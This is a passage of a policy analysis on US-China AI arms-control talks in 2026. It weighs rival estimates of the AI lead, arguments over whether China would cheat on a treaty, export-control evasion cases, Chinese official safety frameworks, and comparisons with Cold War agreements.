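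The two sides currently seem to see the lead differently. Trump put the US lead at a year to a year and a half, roughly twice the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent had said Beijing wanted to talk because it was behind. Some of these claims are surely for show, and officials may have more sober estimates in private.

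Waiting for a bigger lead could also make a treaty harder to verify. The United States has some time on hardware, since Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over key parts of the chip industry will last another five to ten years. But the checks that a treaty needs may become unreliable sooner, as dangerous projects come to need fewer chips. By then the United States might have more leverage over China but much less ability to verify that China was complying.

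Washington could offer to relax its chip controls in return for limits that inspectors could check. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by KPBS, says the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts its access to computing power. The offer will be worth less as China makes more of its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy because they want to build their own, although he thinks they are many years behind.

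### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg think any bargain with China would be a mistake, whichever country was ahead. They argue that China favours AI treaties because American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese government would let its own companies cheat. They add that China is behind, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They want the United States to deny China chips, tools and expertise, and to advance as quickly as possible.

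Much of their evidence concerns export controls. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers said to contain restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents found at least 11 Chinese organisations trying to use restricted chips through cloud services. These cases are good evidence that chips are hard to track, but weaker evidence of whether China would keep an agreement it had made, because it never agreed to the American controls.

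The CFC-11 case is a closer comparison, because China belonged to the treaty that its foam makers broke. The Chinese government's crackdown on them suggests that it may comply when others can see a violation. But it had little to gain from illegal foam and would have much to gain from a secret lead in AI.

Dodge and Hochberg also say that nobody can inspect or cap the inputs to AI, including computing time. This is hard to reconcile with their own plan, which uses export controls to try to cap China's computing power. Smugglers who could fool treaty inspectors could fool customs officers too. Their best reply would be that imperfectly enforced export controls still slow China and do the United States fairly little harm, whereas an imperfectly enforced treaty would slow the United States as well.

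Their argument is weaker against small agreements. Harding proposes judging the summits by what China carries out, and the incident channel offers a low-risk way to test that. If a serious incident became public and one government had never reported it, the other would have evidence about whether its partner keeps agreements, without having given up any of its own research.

### What Beijing fears

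Whether China would cheat depends partly on whether its leaders think advanced AI is dangerous to China itself. Xi has said several times that AI must stay under human control, but he could say this whether or not he believed it. Better evidence comes from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a technical document that Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the framework puts human control at the top of its principles for trustworthy AI. It recommends "circuit breakers" that could shut a system down in extreme situations, and warns that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

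Sheehan and Singer think the document is mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, so it is more likely to reflect real concern than a speech to foreigners would be. But it is not binding, and China's binding AI rules have mostly covered politically sensitive content. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk. The DigiChina analyst similarly expects China to write rules for AI agents while speeding up their development, because it hopes to leapfrog the United States.

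A government that fears American AI wants the United States to slow down but would gain by secretly carrying on itself, while one that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to hold back even when nobody is watching. Chen's article is mostly evidence of the first fear, since he wrote about hostile forces and foreign spies. He also called for China to speed up work on a system for managing AI risks (AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)), which could be a response to either fear.

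Chinese scholars who take part in unofficial talks with Americans express the second fear more clearly. The Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of these talks since 2019. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of the participants at the centre, lists loss of control over advanced AI among the risks shared by both countries. But he also says that mutual openness about strategic weapons will be difficult in the near term, and that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. These scholars want more talks, and they do not speak for the government.

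Beijing has as much reason to doubt Trump's restraint as Washington has to doubt Xi's. Trump called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, with "some bad elements" that people have to watch, and a president who believes that will see little reason to give up a lead.

### How this compares with earlier agreements

The conditions that helped earlier rivals limit important weapons are mostly missing. The United States and China are not equal in AI, and neither has concluded that it cannot win. AI is also far more useful to both than the weapons that states gave up most readily. Governments could only partly check whether a limit was being kept. They could count new chips and watch large data centres, but they could not yet tell what an operating data centre was training.

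Journalists have compared the new incident channel to the Cold War telephone hotline. Washington and Moscow agreed on that hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. They signed the partial test ban less than two months later, though they had already been negotiating about nuclear tests for nearly five years. The announced topics of the US-China dialogue are testing before release, human control and warnings about incidents, and do not include a limit on training.
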